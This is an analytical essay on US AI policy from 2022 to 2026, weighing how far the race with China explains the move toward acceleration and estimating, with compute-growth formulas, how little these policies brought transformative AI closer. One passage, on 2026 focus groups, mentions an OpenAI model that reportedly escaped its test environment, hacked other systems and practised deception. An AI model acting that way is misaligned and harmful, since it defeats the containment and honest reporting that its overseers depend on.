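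In August, OpenAI agreed to lease about eight gigawatts of computing capacity in Ohio from SoftBank's SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reports that the lease on the 10-gigawatt campus runs for 20 years. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and construction is expected to continue until 2032.

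SB Energy's plans for the project cover nearby private land as well as federal land (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). In November the company halved the project area in its state permit application, at least partly because of cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). The next day, Pike County (2026) published draft terms for public comment, before officials had reached a final agreement with SB Energy. The county still expected construction to begin that year.

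Of the large data centre projects, the Ohio campus is the most likely to owe its existence to federal policy, and both presidents contributed. Officials began looking for sites while Biden's order was in force. But the project as planned depends on Trump having dropped Biden's clean power condition, which SB Energy could not have met with 9.2 gigawatts of ordinary gas generation. Even if the first buildings open on time in 2028, they will miss Biden's target of having data centres on federal land at full capacity by the end of 2027.

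## How much of the shift does the race argument explain?

Biden and Trump both cited foreign rivals when they ordered agencies to speed up data centre construction, but that may not be why they signed the orders. Fear of China probably caused Biden's limits on chip sales. It explains much less about the repeal of his 2023 AI order or the campaign against state AI laws, both of which Republicans had other reasons to want.

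The race argument could have played any of three roles in a policy. It could have been a cause, so that officials would have chosen differently if they hadn't worried about China. It could have won over people whose votes the policy needed. Or officials could have added it as a justification after deciding on other grounds.

| Role | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Cause | Officials made the argument before the decision and in private, and changed the policy when their view of China changed |
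| Coalition-builder | People who would normally oppose the policy came round to it once somebody raised China |
| Justification | Officials raised China late, used it for opposite policies, or wanted the policy for other reasons |

Officials' sincere belief in the race argument doesn't show that it caused the shift, because an official who fears China may also dislike regulation and might have cut the same rules anyway. To judge the argument's influence, it helps to look at policies that officials adopted despite having other reasons not to, and at votes that went against the argument.

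### How companies used the argument

Technology companies were warning about China long before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors traced how companies used the argument from 2017 to 2025, and the Transformer article is based on their study. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

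A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for his testimony. If someone suggested breaking up Facebook, his prepared answer was that this would strengthen Chinese companies. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race*, published in April 2023, quotes the notes and describes similar arguments against antitrust and privacy bills. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then made much the same case in a letter. Politico found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

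Companies and investors later used the argument to oppose AI rules. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

Technology companies opposed rules on facial recognition, antitrust, privacy and safety testing, which otherwise have little in common. This suggests that companies usually disliked a rule first and then looked to China for an argument against it. The pattern doesn't show whether politicians believed them. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that you could attach the word China to anything "and you can get it done". She follows these debates closely, but the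 argument has succeeded less often in congressional votes than she suggests.

The people documenting this lobbying have interests too. AI Now is a long-standing critic of large technology companies. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded work at two think tanks that Transformer says helped shape Biden's approach to China. Transformer discloses the funding and names the foundation among those who influenced the administration, which makes its account more credible.

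### What senators heard

Senators heard versions of the race argument from the start. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the transcripts by theme.

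Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American AI companies served the nation's values and interests. She calls the last belief "AI nationalism". William Dally, an Nvidia executive, told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that AI developed in China would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

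Leach shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but not who persuaded whom. Coons, for example, may have held his view of China for years before any AI executive testified. Her method also depends on one reader's judgement about which passages belong together. The paper is inconsistent about the number of witnesses, with ten industry representatives listed among 16 participants in one place, instead of 21.

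The subcommittee's leaders also heard all this and still proposed strict rules. In September 2023 its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan that would require companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models. Licensing would have burdened companies far more than the reports Biden required a month later.

By May 2025 the mood had changed. When Ted Cruz announced his Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Abiri quotes Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreeing at the hearing that "we want to win against China". Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

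Two years earlier, at the first of the hearings Leach studied, Altman had suggested a new federal agency to license powerful models. China was a rival both times, though DeepSeek's R1 had made it seem a closer one by 2025. The arrival of a president who disliked regulation explains Altman's change at least as well as the race with China does.

Cantwell agreed with Cruz about beating China but then helped lead the fight against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Every Senate Democrat voted to remove it. Cruz's opponents shared his goal, whether or not he had persuaded them of it, but this didn't win him their votes.

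### What officials said in private

The strongest evidence that the race argument affected policy comes from Biden's officials. Axios reported in January 2025 that these officials raised China whenever they spoke on background, and that they planned "every move" to stop it from getting ahead in AI. If officials had only been using China to sell their policies, they would have had less reason to stress it when speaking anonymously. However, the quoted wording is the reporters' summary, and the officials were about to leave office and may have wanted to make their record look consistent.

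The October 2022 export controls are consistent with officials' stated concern about competition with China. The controls cost Nvidia and American chip equipment makers sales in one of their largest markets. Officials who wanted to please the industry would not have chosen that policy, and without a rival the government would have had no reason to restrict the exports at all.

Some of the officials responsible for the controls had worked on the subject before taking office. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the controls partly to Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford, and all three had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, or in the White House science office.

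There is less evidence about what Trump's officials said privately before the January 2025 repeal. The public record suggests China mattered little, because Republicans had promised the repeal six months earlier on other grounds and the documents that carried it out didn't mention China.

### Where the argument failed

The moratorium is the best test of whether the China argument could hold a coalition together, because its supporters needed votes and put China at the centre of their case. They lost 99–1. Most of the resistance that mattered came from Republican governors and senators, the people most likely to accept an argument about a Communist rival. Cruz was still arguing at a conference that September that beating China had to come before efforts to regulate AI, according to Axios. Republican leaders then failed to get preemption into the annual defence bill.

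The race argument has been more effective at persuading Congress to spend money. In July 2022, 17 Republican senators joined Democrats to pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave American chipmaking about $52 billion. Supporters of the act relied heavily on the need to compete with China, and many of those Republicans would normally have objected to subsidies on that scale. The Pentagon's budget request for AI also more than doubled, from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, after companies such as Palantir and Scale AI had campaigned for more. The war in Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT gave Congress other reasons to spend.

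The difference may be that a subsidy spreads its cost across all taxpayers, while the moratorium would have required particular governors to give up power and particular senators to abandon laws their own states had passed.

The argument also did not stop antitrust enforcement. Trump's first administration sued Google and Facebook in 2020, despite Zuckerberg's warning about Chinese companies. Biden rejected the reasoning in a 2021 order on competition, quoted by AI Now, which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The antitrust bills that the lobby group opposed never became law, so its warnings may have had some effect in Congress, although the bills had many other opponents.

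An experiment with politicians found something similar. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) emailed all 7,300 or so American state legislators about AI, randomly varying the content. Some emails told a story about competition with China, and others told one about a man whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators who received a story were 30 per cent more likely to engage than those who got only basic information about the organisation sending the email. The economic and geopolitical emails did no better than the ethical ones, whichever party the legislator belonged to. The experiment measured engagement such as clicks and webinar sign-ups rather than votes, and it took place a year before ChatGPT was released. But it gives no sign that mentioning China is especially effective at getting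 legislators' attention.

A foreign threat also doesn't seem to make Americans like the other party more. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports a survey experiment, not about AI, in which messages about the threat from China didn't significantly reduce any of four measures of partisan hostility. Members of Congress can still make deals with people they dislike, so this is only weak evidence about how coalitions form in Washington.

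### Other explanations for the shift

Trump was cutting regulation in almost every industry. On 31 January 2025 he told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, a stricter version of a policy from his first term. An administration that was cutting rules for banks, power plants and carmakers would probably have cut them for AI companies even if China had no AI industry.

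But a general dislike of regulation can't explain the American AI Exports Program or CAISI's testing of Chinese models. It is also a weak explanation for federal preemption of state AI laws, because many conservatives who want fewer federal rules also want Washington to leave states alone.

Many of the people who set the policy came from the technology industry. Transformer lists David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Sriram Krishnan as a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios as a former executive at Scale AI. JD Vance once worked for an investment firm run by Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Altman personally gave the same amount.

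The donations matter less than the appointments. The fund raised a record $239 million, so each company gave less than half a per cent of the total, and companies often give to whoever wins. Officials who had spent their careers investing in technology were already sympathetic to it. But technology companies disagreed about chip exports, so the industry's influence alone can't explain Trump's choice. Phenomenal World connects his turn towards exports with technology companies that could earn little more under the existing controls and wanted foreign markets. This fits Nvidia's lobbying but not that of Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls.

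Some of the political spending came too late to have caused the shift. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that has raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By then Trump had already repealed Biden's order and published his Action Plan. The fund may still help to protect the new policy.

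Trump had promised more oil, gas and coal since his first campaign, when few politicians had heard of AI data centres. AI later gave him another reason to want power plants he already favoured. His energy emergency declaration left out wind and solar, which fits his promise better than it fits a plan to power data centres as soon as possible.

These explanations overlap, and their importance varies from one policy to another:

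| Policy | Most likely role of the race argument | Strongest other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022–2024 | Cause | Concern about Chinese surveillance and human rights abuses |
| Repeal of the 2023 order | Justification | General deregulation and a party promise |
| Moratorium on state laws | Coalition-builder, but it failed | Companies' wish to avoid state rules |
| Faster permits and more power plants | Partly a cause, more so under Biden | Trump's support for fossil fuels |
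| Chip sales to China, 2025 | Justification, or a sincere belief in the adoption race | Nvidia's lobbying and the government's share of the revenue |

If China had not been a serious competitor, Trump would probably still have repealed Biden's order and promoted gas and coal. But he would have had much less reason to make AI one of his main priorities or to publish an action plan for it. Rivalry with China therefore seems to better explain why AI received so much attention than why Trump preferred fewer rules.

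### What voters think

Voters could have pushed politicians towards the race, and many of them care about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and another 34 per cent said somewhat important. Fifty-four per cent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, although American models were still the best.

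RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. That is a fair reading of the answers about leadership, but people who want the country to lead may also want strict rules for AI companies.

Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if it meant that the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans held this view than opposed it.

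In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, asked 1,040 people to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. TIME reports that 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans chose the careful approach. The question described that approach as keeping tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it hard to reject. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll with a similar result, commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups. These groups want to protect copyright, so they have their own reasons to publicise such findings.

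Voters opposed the moratorium when a survey question about it did not mention China. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports a June 2025 survey in which 763 people who had voted in 2024 answered a plain question about blocking states from regulating AI for ten years. Fifty-five per cent were opposed and 18 per cent were in favour. The institute was critical of the moratorium, but its wording was fair.

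America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people whether the government should limit rapid AI development, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for limits fell from 66 to 50 per cent, while support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent. The effect looks substantial, but the poll had no comparison group, and people who are asked the same question again after hearing about a Chinese threat may guess what answer the pollster expects.

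The closest randomised test predates the policy shift and addressed a different question. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly gave some of them a short news article. One version quoted a national security official on the need to invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.

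The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* found that a message about staying ahead had little effect on people's views of military AI spending or cooperation with China, but one of the warnings about war reduced support for more military spending. Many people wanted both more spending and more cooperation, and saw no conflict between them.

In a newer experiment that did not mention China, Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested how AI policies affect votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and randomly varied a candidate's party and position. Voters in both parties favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported preemption, but Republican-leaning voters in Michigan and Louisiana strongly opposed them.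 In a separate question, 35 per cent agreed with an unattributed quotation from Sacks about removing red tape to help American companies win, and 21 per cent disagreed.

No published experiment seems to have mentioned China to a random half of its participants and then measured support for AI rules. The existing evidence suggests that mentioning China makes some people less supportive of rules, but that at least half of people still want limits. Politicians who cited the race to oppose AI rules were not following public opinion.

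### 2026 as a test

In May 2026, the race argument seems to have changed a pending decision when Trump cited the American lead over China and cancelled his order on voluntary government testing of new models. Axios describes industry and officials then scrambling to find out whether the government would still get access to the best models. Lobbying against the order may have swayed Trump as much as the argument did. The effect was also brief, since he signed a weaker version within two weeks.

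On 12 September Dario Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and Altman, who also head leading AI companies, publicly agreed. According to ABC13's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. On the 14th he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*.

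Fifteen days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

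Trump kept talking about the race. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* that he told reporters in early November he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. The gap between American and Chinese models had changed little since the spring, so the state of the race can't explain why he accepted more in September than in May, but several other things had changed.

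Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August that tested arguments for AI safety rules. In July, warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei about future catastrophes did little to persuade conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and practised deception. Both conservatives and liberals then found the argument about catastrophic risk much more convincing. The incident may have made the danger easier to imagine, but the groups were small and the researchers also changed other parts of the script, so it may not explain the whole change.

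A much larger survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the result more plausible. It covers 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Those who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulation, while political ideology made no difference.

The companies had also changed sides, at least in public. In July 2023 Amodei told senators that pausing American AI development would hand power to adversaries. Once he, Altman and Musk were asking for a slower pace, Trump could no longer easily claim to be protecting American companies from people who wanted to hold them back. Sacks replied instead that the executives could stop building superintelligence whenever they liked. Trump moved soon after the industry did, which suggests that the companies' wishes mattered a good deal, perhaps more than the rivalry with China they had so often invoked.

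An election was also coming, and voters in both parties were complaining about data centres, electricity bills and the loss of farmland. Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but warned against losing the American edge over China. His position let Republicans respond to worried voters without giving up the race argument.

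The guardrails were easy to reconcile with a race because they were voluntary. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. The race argument may have helped to keep the Accord voluntary, though Trump's general dislike of regulation would also have been a reason to do so.

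Talks with China offered a way to address the race argument's central objection to regulation, that rules would bind American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Engagious found that some conservative men raised this worry, and that most of them supported a binding international agreement. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that he gave no details.

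Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Until the two governments put specific commitments in writing, American officials can still cite China as a reason not to impose legal limits on American companies.

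## Does the shift bring transformative AI closer?

The federal policies favouring acceleration have probably brought transformative AI closer by no more than a few weeks so far. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Companies move towards it mainly by using more training compute and finding better algorithms, and most of the policies did little to help with either. The national AGI programme that the USCC proposed might have brought it most of a year closer, but only with a far larger budget than the programme's main supporter suggested.

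### How much time extra computing power saves

Researchers define effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company can double its effective compute by doing twice as many operations, or by finding a method that needs half as many for the same result. If training compute grows by a factor of *c* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*, effective compute grows by a factor of *c* × *a*.

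Suppose a policy gives a company a one-off gain in computing power by a factor of *k*. The company then reaches each level of capability early, by however long ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same gain. In years:

time saved = ln *k* ÷ (ln *c* + ln *a*)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about thirtyfold a year. For a doubling of compute, the formula gives ln 2 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 6), or about 0.2 years.

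| Growth in training compute per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Time saved by 10 per cent more compute | By twice as much | By ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 10 days | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 11 days | 2.6 months | 9 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 13 days | 3.1 months | 10 months |
| 5-fold | None | 22 days | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 5-fold | 50-fold | 6 days | 1.5 months | 5 months |

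The second row uses the growth rate of Anthropic's compute spending, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The third uses an older estimate of algorithmic progress, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites. The last two use the extremes of Ho and colleagues' very wide range.

The range is wide because algorithmic progress is hard to observe directly. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family differ in size but share a training method, so the comparison shows roughly how much capability extra compute adds. Frontier models improved faster than their extra compute could explain, and Ho and colleagues attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were fourfold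 and fivefold a year using two of the families, but twentyfold using the third, and they did not know why.

The time saved depends on the total growth in effective compute, not on the split between compute and algorithms. Frontier models gained 0.55 points a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. Compute alone would have had to grow about 26-fold a year to produce those gains, which is close to the thirtyfold growth used here. This check isn't fully independent, since it relies on the same Llama models, but it means that an error in the split matters less than it might seem.

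### Where the formula falls short

Researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms, so extra chips can speed up algorithmic progress. Suppose a company permanently doubled its compute, and this let it improve its algorithms eightfold a year instead of sixfold. Progress that would otherwise have taken three years would take about five months less, twice the saving the formula gives.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies do the reverse and cap the share of their compute that goes to making models more capable. For an example company that starts at 64 per cent, they roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The simple formula gives only five months for the same cut. The difference is probably due to the research that companies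 would no longer be able to do.

Compute and algorithms are also less separate than the formula suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Some of the progress that Ho and colleagues credit to algorithms might therefore have depended on bigger training runs. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

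A lasting increase in the growth rate also matters more than a one-off gain. A company that gets 20 per cent more compute once will save about 20 days, however far away transformative AI is. If policy instead raised the annual growth of training compute from fivefold to sixfold, it would save almost two months over three years, or six months over ten years.

But companies may struggle to keep up the current rate. Epoch AI found that about a third of the growth in training compute came from longer training runs, which may reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The computing power of new AI chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have outpaced that growth partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, as Epoch AI explains, but they can't do so forever. Once they use most of the supply, a policy that increases the supply would affect the frontier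 more than it does now.

AI that helps with its own development could make algorithms improve much faster. In that case, each gain in compute would save fewer days, as the last row of the table shows. A company that was ten days ahead when this process began would probably stay about ten days ahead, although ten days might by then be a large difference in capability.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

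Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that recent growth in capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the figure includes the training that follows a model's first stage. A commenter there points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more.

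Kaplan's examples come from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

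The later models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and Anthropic did not test every model under the same conditions. Still, the comparisons are good evidence that companies can make models much more capable without a larger first stage of training.

This weakens the case that building data centres faster will bring transformative AI much closer. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. That is less than 2 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

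A shortage of data centres therefore probably didn't limit the final training run of most Claude models. The rest of the money went to serving customers, running experiments and training other models. The experiments matter a lot, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Faster construction could bring transformative AI closer by letting researchers run more experiments, but it would more certainly let more people use existing models.

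That could change as AI takes over more of the research. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a company with more compute can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If both are right, a data centre that opens in 2028 may do more to advance AI than a similar one did in 2025.

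### What each policy could save

The next table shows the formula's results for the main policies under rough, mostly generous assumptions, with fivefold growth in compute and sixfold gains from algorithms.

| Policy | What it speeds up | Assumption | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 order | Development | Anthropic alone saves $5 million a year in reporting costs and spends it on compute | About 20 minutes |
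| Faster permits | Construction | A fifth of a company's compute arrives three months early | 10 days |
| Full tax deduction for chips | Construction | Compute costs 2 per cent less | 2 days |
| Help for agencies and businesses to use AI | Adoption | No extra training compute | None directly |
| AGI programme on Kuiken's largest budget | Development | One company gets $10 billion of compute a year for three years | 3 to 4 weeks |
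| AGI programme on the scale of Apollo | Development | Two years' growth in training compute arrives at once | 11 months |

The $5 million is what the whole industry might have paid expensive lawyers for the reports, so counting all of it as one company's savings overstates the gain. Repeal could have saved more time if companies would otherwise have delayed training while they answered officials' questions. But Biden's order did not require them to wait for approval, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below its reporting threshold.

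The effect of faster permitting is harder to judge. If a company could bring its entire construction schedule forward by three months, it would reach a given capability only about six weeks earlier, because algorithms would still improve at their usual pace. The gain could be smaller if outsiders have overestimated training compute. With threefold growth in compute and tenfold gains from algorithms, it would be about a month.

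No federal order could have sped up construction much, since many of the delays come from grid connections, equipment and local decisions. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A company that started one because of Trump's July 2025 permitting order would typically finish it in the second half of 2027. The order may have helped some projects already under way, but it can't have contributed much to the models of 2025 and 2026.

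The tax deduction, which Congress restored in July 2025, is easier to value. Companies could already deduct the cost of chips over several years, so the gain comes from getting the tax savings sooner. For a profitable company that pays the 21 per cent federal rate and has an 8 per cent annual cost of capital, this makes chips about 2 per cent cheaper.

The Action Plan's many adoption measures mostly affect who uses AI rather than how capable it is. They could help pay for more compute if new customers brought in enough money. But in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for the first year, which would pay for almost no compute. New users also need computing power that a company might otherwise use for research. Adoption can still bring transformative AI closer in the long run, because investors fund data centres when they expect people to pay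 for AI.

A national AGI programme could have had the largest effect, but that depends on its budget. By late 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute. Kuiken's highest figure, $30 billion over three years, would have raised that spending by only about a quarter even if Anthropic had received all of it. The same money would have had a larger effect in 2025, when companies were spending much less, and a smaller one if the government had divided it among several companies.

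In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a national project with government funding on the scale of Apollo might complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times as many operations as OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the trend. Matching Apollo's spending relative to the size of the economy would take more than $200 billion a year today.

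Two years' growth in compute would save only 11 months, because the project could not also get two years' worth of new algorithms. It might even slow algorithmic progress by taking chips away from experiments or keeping researchers from sharing ideas. Eleven months would still be a very large change, much more than any policy Trump or Biden actually adopted could plausibly have achieved.

### Policies that pull the other way

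Trump's tariffs also made AI development more expensive. In 2025 he raised tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50 per cent and imposed the same rate on many copper products. Data centres, power lines and transformers all need these metals. He exempted most chips and servers, the most expensive part of a data centre, from his broader tariffs. If the remaining tariffs raised the total cost of compute by 5 per cent and companies didn't increase their budgets, a given capability would arrive about five days later.

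In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. A leading AI company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can easily afford the fee, but a university or small start-up often can't.

The administration also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's 2026 budget by more than half. The foundation funds much of America's academic computer science. The administration wanted to protect AI research, and Congress rejected most of the cut, but by then the foundation had cancelled more than a thousand grants in various fields.

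The fee and the cancelled grants could matter more than tariffs because they affect the supply of researchers year after year. If they reduced algorithmic progress from sixfold to 5.5-fold a year, they would delay AI progress by about four weeks over three years, which is more than the assumed gain from faster permits. The real effect is probably smaller in the short run, since companies now do most frontier research. It could grow as fewer students train in the United States and go on to work for those companies.

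Selling a tenth of America's AI chips to China would barely change when someone first reached transformative AI, but it would shorten America's lead by about 11 weeks. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, so the sales would almost double China's compute. American companies would lose about 11 days, while Chinese companies would gain about ten weeks if their compute and algorithms grew at American rates.

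Some chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. That is about as much as Anthropic was spending on compute each month by late 2026. Sales to friendlier countries are less of a loss to the US, because American companies can often rent the chips there.

### Did the new policies encourage investment?

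Much of the spending boom was under way before Trump took office. On 3 January 2025 Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the financial year ending that June. In October 2024 Amazon had said it expected its capital spending to be about $75 billion that year and more in 2025.

Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google rose about 60 per cent, from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to $240 billion in 2024. Luong's figure for 2025, at least $350 billion, is about 45 per cent higher than the 2024 total. Because that figure is a minimum and covers only AI-related investment, the smaller increase is not good evidence that growth slowed, but it is also not evidence that Trump's return caused a sudden jump.

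Spending rose much further after that. Epoch AI says the industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. A friendly government may have made investors more willing to fund such expensive projects, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was also growing rapidly, which would have attracted investment under almost any president.

Computing power is a better measure than dollars, because higher prices can raise spending without adding any chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was fastest in the year Biden signed his AI order, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It has since been fairly steady under both presidents.

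Policy may have had an effect even though growth stayed steady. Growing 2.5-fold every year gets harder as an industry gets bigger, and federal support may have helped companies keep up that pace. But even if a quarter of a leading company's computing power existed only because of the new policies, those policies would have brought its models forward by about a month.

### Rules that never arrived, and China's response

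The formula counts only the rules that existed, but the best argument for the repeal was that heavier rules might have followed. In the Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, the White House said that Biden's 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Avoiding such a regime could be the largest effect of the shift, depending on what the rules would have been.

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 licensing plan could have delayed AI research by keeping companies from starting a new frontier model until they had a licence for the previous one. Suppose a company had to wait three months for a licence after training each model. If it could develop the next model while it waited, the public would get each model three months late, but research would continue almost on schedule. If it had to get the licence first, it would lose a year over four models.

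Congress had not passed an AI licensing law when Trump returned to office, and Republicans had just won control of both chambers, so a new one was unlikely whether or not he repealed Biden's order. An agency could have imposed lighter rules under existing law, but those would have caused shorter delays than licensing.

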